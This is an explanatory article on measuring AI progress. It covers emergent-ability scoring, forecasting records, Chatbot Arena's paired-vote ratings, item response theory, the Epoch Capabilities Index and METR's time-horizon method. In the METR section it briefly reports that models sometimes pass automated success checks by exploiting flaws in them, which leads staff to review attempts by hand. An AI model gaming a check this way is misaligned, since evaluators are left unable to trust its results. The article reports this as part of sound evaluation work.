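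Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model is equally likely to get each one right, independently of the others. If the examiner gives credit only when all ten steps are right, the model's chance of getting credit is its per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

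| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step task, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% adds one and a half correct steps on average, but it raises the chance of getting every step right from about 11% to 60%. A model with 50% accuracy on each step would most likely score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks, and an observer would conclude that it had no ability. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic problems by how many digits were wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jumps became gradual improvement. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit.

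This is a strong explanation of many jumps in the graphs, and it fits OpenAI's success with logarithms. In the ten-step example, the logarithm of full success is ten times the logarithm of per-step accuracy, so it changes smoothly. But the harsh rule is often the one that matters to a user, since a program with one wrong line may be useless and a proof with one false step is invalid. For that user the jump from 11% to 60% is real, even if a researcher with the right measure could have predicted it. Forecasters in 2022 rarely had that measure, because companies mostly published final scores. Having it might improve predictions, and its absence helps explain why forecasts based on published scores went wrong.

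### Predictions of a plateau

Some people expected progress to stall. In March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger models would not bring genuine understanding or reliability. Later that year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text by 2026, which might slow progress unless they found new sources of data or used data more efficiently. In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau, though he said he might be wrong.

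These were poor predictions of what models would be able to do. Minerva and GPT-4 appeared within about a year of Marcus's essay. Eleven months after Gates's interview, OpenAI announced o1 and reported large gains in competition mathematics. By the end of 2025, the best systems solved about 41% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with 2% a year earlier.

The reasoning behind these forecasts holds up better. Much of the improvement after 2023 came from reasoning training, which needs less new human writing than pre-training does. Epoch AI found a slower trend for models without such training, which suggests that Gates was right to expect less from the older methods alone, although those models also kept improving. He wrongly assumed that developers would keep to those methods. Marcus's complaint about reliability is harder to settle with test scores, because a model's average score can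 rise a good deal while the model still fails in ways that its user cannot foresee.

### Did later forecasts do better?

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted in a survey where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
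|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, and one benchmark forecast was too high, which was unusual. It helped that most of the respondents followed AI closely and expected fast progress. Half thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030. It also helped that many had seen the first results of OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Steinhardt's good forecasts also came just after Minerva, so people seem to predict the year after a jump much better than the jump itself.

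Respondents' largest error was about revenue. Many assumed that it would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, even from a corrected starting figure. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

In 2026, AI again improved faster than forecasters expected. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

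Mathematics produced the widest errors. In the late summer of 2025, the same panel's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Some gave low numbers because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so not all of the gap is a misjudgement of AI. The waiting rule does not explain the forecasts made just before the Riemann proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was about 2035, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, though some of the entries behind that date were probably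 outdated. These forecasters had already seen AI's sudden progress in the Navier–Stokes solution and hundreds of smaller results, but most still expected the hardest problem to remain unsolved for years.

Outside mathematics, the misses were smaller. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January, some of which colleagues had thought too bold. By mid-August, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted overall. Progress was far ahead of schedule in mathematics, a little ahead in playing computer games, and roughly on schedule in making videos and organising events. No AI had yet planned a wedding for a hundred guests from start to finish, which the author had given a 20% chance of happening by the end of the year. The author also warns that tasks that are easy to specify, and so easy to forecast and score, tend to be easier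 for AI. A record of forecasts mostly about such tasks will overstate how much people have underestimated AI in general.

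## How can models that took different tests be placed on one scale?

A test that separates the best models of 2026 would have given nearly every model of 2023 a score close to zero, and most tests from 2023 are now too easy. Two models released three years apart may therefore have no useful test in common. Chess federations have a similar problem, since nobody plays everyone, and they solve it with ratings that link players through shared opponents. Researchers have adapted this idea to language models by having people vote between pairs of answers, or by treating each benchmark as an opponent with its own rating.

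### Ratings from paired votes

In May 2023, researchers at Berkeley and other universities opened Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Because visitors write the questions, there is no answer key to memorise and no maximum score.

The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. The chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

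*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is A's rating minus B's.

| A's lead in points | Expected share of votes for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A program starts with arbitrary ratings and adjusts them until they make the votes people cast as probable as possible. Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, and B wins 64% against model C. The program puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It then predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two. The prediction can fail if people like different models for different reasons, because then a single rating per model can't capture their preferences.

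At first the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game. That suits players who improve over time, but it makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes. In December 2023 the site began calculating ratings from all the votes at once, since a fixed version of a model does not improve between votes.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. In the site's first table, the open-weight model Vicuna-13B led with 1,169 points. A week later, after the site had added GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5, Vicuna's rating was 1,083, although nobody had changed the model. GPT-4 entered with 1,274 points and GPT-3.5 with 1,155, which implies that GPT-4 would win about two votes in three against GPT-3.5. Tracking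 the frontier over several years requires keeping old models in the pool, or at least having an unbroken chain of visitor comparisons that links old models to new ones.

### What the voters reward

Voters are not expert markers, but their votes usually match expert judgments. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had experts judge a sample of the site's conversations. The experts agreed with the visitors' votes roughly 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other roughly 80% to 90% of the time.

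Voters also like long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024 the site's researchers added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They then estimated each feature's effect on votes together with the ratings. Length mattered far more than the rest. After the correction, GPT-4o mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction may go too far, because some long answers are better for the extra material they contain.

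Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the site favoured large companies. They found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result tends to get an inflated score. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In one experiment, training a model on more of this data roughly doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test.

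The operators replied that any developer could test models privately, under a policy they had published in 2024. They said they list a score only for the model a company releases, and that they keep collecting votes after the release. They also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure votes on the site.

The reply addresses chance errors in the ratings but not voters' preferences for style. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest-rated variant will look about 20 points too good, and fresh votes after the release will remove that error. But if the variants differ in style, the company can choose the one voters like most, and that variant will keep its advantage in fresh votes. For example, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took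 second place on the site, while the downloadable version later entered at 32nd. Arena ratings are good evidence of which answers people prefer, but a rating can rise because of better style as well as better reasoning.

### Treating a test as an opponent

Examiners had to compare pupils who sat different papers long before anyone had to compare chatbots. Their method, item response theory, gives the chance that a test-taker succeeds on a question as

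*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Each test-taker has an ability *θ* (theta), and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises around that point. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 if *a* is 1 and by about 7.4 if *a* is 2. The S-shaped curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, with the question in place of the opponent, except that some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others.

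The log-odds of success equal *a*(*θ* − *b*), a straight line in *θ*, so a small example is easy to solve by hand. The example treats each whole test as one question and a model's average score as its chance of success.

| Model | Score on test 1 | Score on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

Model A took only test 1 and model C took only test 2, but model B took both. We set the difficulty of test 1 at 0 and, for now, the discrimination of both tests at 1. A scored 50% on test 1, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, 0. B scored 88% on test 1, which corresponds to log-odds of about 2, so its ability is 2. B scored only 27% on test 2, which corresponds to log-odds of about −1, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's ability, at 3. C scored 73% on test 2, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1, so its ability is 4, four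 units above A's. The formula predicts that C would score 98% on test 1 and that A would score 5% on test 2.

The weak point is the assumption about discrimination. If test 2 has a discrimination of 2, the same scores give it a difficulty of 2.5 and give C an ability of 3. If the models came out a year apart, progress is steady under the first assumption, from 0 to 2 to 4, but slows under the second, from 0 to 2 to 3. The ranking is the same in both cases, and the four scores are not enough to tell which assumption is right. If a second model had taken both tests and scored differently from B, comparing the log-odds gap between the two models on each test would show how much more sharply one test discriminates than the other.

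### The Rosetta Stone estimate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The researchers excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the total if every model had taken every test. From these they estimated an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope (the discrimination) for each benchmark.

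The method uses a benchmark's average score because results on individual questions are often unavailable. The benchmark's slope then reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer one can answer most of them, so the score rises quickly over a narrow range of ability. The score rises more slowly when the questions range from easy to very hard.

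The computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. The researchers set both by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

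On average, the fitted model accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Its difficulty estimates for the newest tests are less certain because almost every language model scores near zero on them, where the curve is flat. The researchers think the method probably makes these tests look harder than they are.

They estimate that the frontier gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is roughly the improvement from GPT-4, which has an estimated ability of 1.60, to GPT-5, at 2.65. By definition, one unit multiplies the odds of success on WinoGrande by 2.7, but that test is too easy to reveal much about modern models. The researchers also relate their scale to the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. One unit corresponds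 to tasks about 40 times longer.

The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 2.4 years, a rate of 0.44 units a year, which is just below the bottom of the interval. The estimate of 0.55 is higher because it comes from a line through all the record-setting models, not just those two. The measured pace depends on the starting model, as it does on a single benchmark.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

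Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These models were 0.84 units apart on the earlier scale, so one old unit equals about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. This is close to the figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models, though that figure covers a shorter period.

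According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new version also estimates its own uncertainty, using Bayesian statistics to produce a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best guess. The calculation allows some tests to be noisier than others and assumes that noise shrinks as a score approaches 0% or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores outside that range are of little use for estimating its exact position.

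| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

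These values come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, so they exclude models released that autumn. The last four are too close together to rank with any confidence. Extending the trend line gives a projection of about 169 for a record-setting model released at the start of December, with a 90% range from 165 to 175. No model in the September data had been measured at that level.

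The index's early values are the least certain. It puts the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 121.9, about four points below the March version, but the two intervals overlap and the two versions may not have taken the same tests. The gap is therefore weak evidence for users' complaints that summer that GPT-4 was getting worse.

Epoch AI points out that an ECI value has no meaning on its own, but one can translate it into expected test scores. In one of Epoch AI's datasets, GPT-5 mini had an ECI of about 142 when run with a medium amount of reasoning. It scored 78% on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, and 19% on FrontierMath.

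The same gain in ECI points also raises scores by different amounts on different tests. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about 11 months to make that climb on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. AI would therefore seem to improve much faster to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML, although according to the index the whole difference comes from the tests.

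### A weighted average that needs rebuilding

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results on a fixed set of tests. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four categories that count for 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Four tests count for 15% each. They require models to complete office projects that would take a team several weeks, change open-source software, carry out scientific tasks on a computer's command line, and answer factual questions without making anything up.

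This index also uses paired comparisons. In the office test, AI judges compare two models' work, and the company combines their preferences with pass-or-fail checks to produce a rating like Chatbot Arena's. It draws the judges from a panel of three models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to avoid favouring one developer's models. It then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score, so a lead of 100 rating points adds 5 percentage points on this test and 0.75 points to the whole index.

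The average is easy to understand, and every model takes the same tests under the same conditions, whereas the ECI combines results from many sources. But people choose the weights, and some of the tests are small. Three tests that make up 35% of the index contain only 176 tasks in total.

A bigger drawback for measuring progress is that the index has to change as models master its tests. According to VentureBeat, the best scores dropped from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced the previous one in January 2026, although the models had not become worse. Five months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on version 4.0. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and version 5 followed in the autumn. Changing the grader can also affect scores. They rose slightly in August, when Artificial Analysis updated the AI models that mark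 some of the answers.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led version 5 with 65, and Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. June's 64.9 and November's 65 come from different sets of tests, so their similarity doesn't mean that progress stopped. Because the tests differ, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who lists the scores in an online gallery of models, keeps the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields. Models with scores on both could link the two versions, as model B did in the worked example.

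Even within one version, percentage differences in the index are misleading. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* compares Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. The cost ratio is meaningful, but the 5.7 percent is not, because an easier set of tests would have given both models higher scores and a different percentage. On the ECI, the two models are 4.7 points apart, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. That gap can be compared with gaps between other models, though whether it is worth twice the price depends on the buyer's work.

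### Does one number hide uneven skills?

In the Rosetta Stone data, some models score higher or lower on particular tests than their overall ability predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models fell short of their predicted scores and Gemini models exceeded theirs. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed a very similar collection of scores and found that two underlying quantities explained most of the variation. The first was close to general ability. He called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

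A single scale fits the data well partly because models improved so much between 2023 and 2025 that nearly every skill rose together. Any sensible single number would account for most of the variation over that period. Among models released at about the same time, general ability varies much less, so specialised skills matter more. The ten best models in the Rosetta Stone data were within about 0.2 units of each other, less than half a year of progress. A programmer choosing between them would learn more from coding tests than from the overall ranking.

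The choice of skills in the collection is the more serious problem for measuring the pace over several years. The researchers say their tests probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Models have improved unusually fast in these areas, which are also where forecasters underestimated them most. A collection with more tests of organising events or running a business might show slower progress. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but scales them all to the same level as the general index. The separate indices can therefore show that a model is better at mathematics than its general ability would suggest, but they are not designed to show that models in general are better at mathematics than at programming.

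### How much of the scale is assumption?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The statistical model does not prove this, because one can rewrite it without changing any prediction. Take each ability *θ* and each difficulty *b*, and replace them with *c* = e^*θ* and *d* = e^*b*. The formula for the expected score becomes

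*P* = *c*^*a* / (*c*^*a* + *d*^*a*)

Every model's expected score on every test stays the same. But *θ* rises linearly, by 0.55 a year, while *c* grows exponentially, by 73% a year. Both scales fit every benchmark result equally well, so no result could show which is the true one.

Capability has no natural unit, and item response theory does not change that. It replaces an arbitrary choice of unit for each test with one choice for all of them, which is that equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success on any given test by equal amounts. This choice is reasonable and prevents saturation from looking like a slowdown, but claims about acceleration still depend on it, including Epoch AI's finding that the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

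The results also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, its questions would count about twice as much, even though every model's answers were the same. Analysing individual questions would avoid this, but developers rarely publish results for each question.

Adding new data seems to move the scores only a little. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.1 in the September 2026 data, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress. However, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 hides some of the uncertainty. If the tests understated the real distance between those two models, each ECI point would represent more improvement than it appears to, and the intervals around the other models would not show this.

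### Training towards the tests

Both indices use tests whose names are public, and developers know that customers and investors read the results. A company can train a model on similar questions and raise its score without making the model much better at anything else. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can overestimate some models as a result. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for the tests more aggressively. If so, its index understates how far those models are behind the best proprietary ones.

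Developers can also report only their best results. Epoch AI uses some of their figures, particularly for older benchmarks, but it also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones. This reduces selective reporting, but a model trained for a particular test will still do well on it no matter who runs it.

Private questions are a better defence, and Artificial Analysis gave them more weight in its September update. Its test of office software, for example, uses 657 tasks that developers have not seen. Developers can still practise on similar public tasks, because they know what kind of work the test involves. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal tests, but the scores from this version are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a reference page called *Epoch AI*.

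Training towards tests exaggerates the pace only if developers do more of it over time, or get better at it. If it had added five points to every model's score since 2023, all the scores would be too high but the yearly gain would be the same. The effect has plausibly grown, because reasoning training works best on tasks with checkable answers, and most benchmarks use such tasks. Combining 40 benchmarks does little to correct for this, because the training could inflate scores on all of them together.

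## How is progress measured by the length of the tasks a model can finish?

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no unit, so it is hard to picture what a model can do with 14 more points. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, uses a familiar unit, working time. It defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model finishes in about half of its attempts. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and the best public models of November 2026 reach up to 27 hours.

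METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, split off from another AI safety group in 2023 and has about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. Researchers and investors watch its chart of time horizons closely, and some draw far stronger conclusions from it than the method can support.

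### From tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, and most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours.

| Example task | Time for a skilled person |
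|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Find a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between two formats, given examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them, usually giving them the same instructions and tools as the models. Kwa and colleagues defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers estimated the length.

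Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models sometimes pass such a check by exploiting a flaw in it, so METR's staff now review suspicious attempts by hand. The researchers also gave less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of four counted as much as two unrelated tasks.

For each model, they fitted a curve to the chance of success:

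*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* (beta) is the slope. This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human takes rather than estimating it from the models' results. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. Each halving of the task's length adds *β* to the log-odds.

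Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.7 gives about 2, so the task length has to be halved about twice, from 60 minutes to about 15. The same calculation gives the length for any success rate.

| Chance of success | Log-odds | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 4 hours |
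| 50% | 0 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 1.39 | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 2.20 | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 38 seconds |

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line means the horizon grows at a constant percentage rate. For example, if the horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in 21 months, it has doubled three times, or once every seven months.

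Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, although for any given model it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work on its own, as people often assume. When a model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model could run all day without finishing anything. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

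A model that succeeds at half the tasks of a given length will often get the same result each time it tries a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with the chances that the standard curve predicts, that figure would have been about 60%. A user whose model fails at a task therefore often gains little by having it try again.

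The comparison is with a person who is new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. By that measure, a two-hour horizon corresponds to about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. This may partly explain why horizons on AI companies' own tasks are far shorter than METR's, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

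### Three suites and their doubling times

METR has revised its tasks twice since the original paper, largely because few tasks were left that models failed. To convert a doubling time of *D* days into a yearly growth factor, we raise 2 to the power 365/*D*.

| Suite | Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | × 3.4 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | since 2023 | 131 days | × 6.9 |
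| November 2026 update | recent public models | 3.6 months | × 10 |

Both the tasks and the period changed, so the last column can't be read as a simple acceleration. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The original suite and the new one both give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. For models since 2023, the original suite gives 165 days and the new one 131. Roughly half of the drop from 196 to 131 days therefore comes from starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019, and the rest comes mainly from the change of tasks.

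Estimates for individual models moved further than the trend did.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 188 days on the original tasks and every 148 days on the new ones, although the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them.

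The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of labor. For example, four people who each attempt a 30-hour task spend a combined three working weeks on it.

By May 2026, this suite was also too easy. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports the 3.6-month doubling time and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update has much longer tasks than the original suite, as well as open-ended tasks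 on which models did worse.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, or about 130 days. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule is based on models that METR had already measured.

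In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They expected a model to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031, or possibly in 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 continued. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, public models would get there around September 2027. This date assumes that growth stays exponential, which the data are not enough to establish. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit the past results about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

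### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this scale

METR did not publish its method for measuring time horizons until 2025, so nobody in the spring of 2023 could have said how fast they were growing. METR's researchers then ran the old models, or close substitutes, on the new tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 about 4 minutes.

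| Model | Release date used by METR | 50% horizon | Average doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | n/a |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 7 months |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 30 seconds | about a year |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 4 months |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew about 120-fold in 49 months, or one doubling every seven months. GPT-4 was roughly on the long-run trend, though it felt like a sudden leap after an unusually slow stretch between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

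METR dates GPT-3.5 by the release of an early version in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Counting from ChatGPT's launch instead would give three doublings in three and a half months, or one every five weeks, which is growth of more than a thousandfold a year. Counting from that launch is also why the MMLU scores gave an absurd rate over the same interval.

Time horizons are useful for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-2 or GPT-5, but they cannot settle whether OpenAI's models improved between March and November 2023. On the current tasks, the November version of GPT-4 has nearly the same horizon as the March version, so the longest horizon on this chart hardly changed in those eight months. On the original tasks, the November version's horizon is 57% longer. The confidence intervals of the two versions overlap almost completely on the current tasks and partly on the original ones (2.5 to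 10.3 minutes for March and 4.0 to 16.1 for November).

### The people behind the times

METR's scale is only as accurate as its measurements of how long people take to finish the tasks. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of experience. METR replies that its tasks call for skilled professionals, and it acknowledges that the horizon depends on which people it compares the models with.

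The trend is easier to defend than the individual horizons. If the testers whose times set the task lengths were all twice as slow as typical engineers, every task would seem twice as long and every horizon would double. On a logarithmic scale, the whole line would move up without changing slope. Even a tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so at the latest pace it would change the date of any milestone by about a year.

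This defence fails if the error varies with task length, as it did on another benchmark. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. For the easiest tasks, these estimates were especially low compared with the times METR's contractors took. That makes the horizons of weaker models too short, so growth looks too fast.

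*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) recalculates the horizons and their trend to account for uncertainty in the human times. METR treats each time as exact, even if it comes from one or two people or from a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 12 hours could then really be 5 hours or 28.

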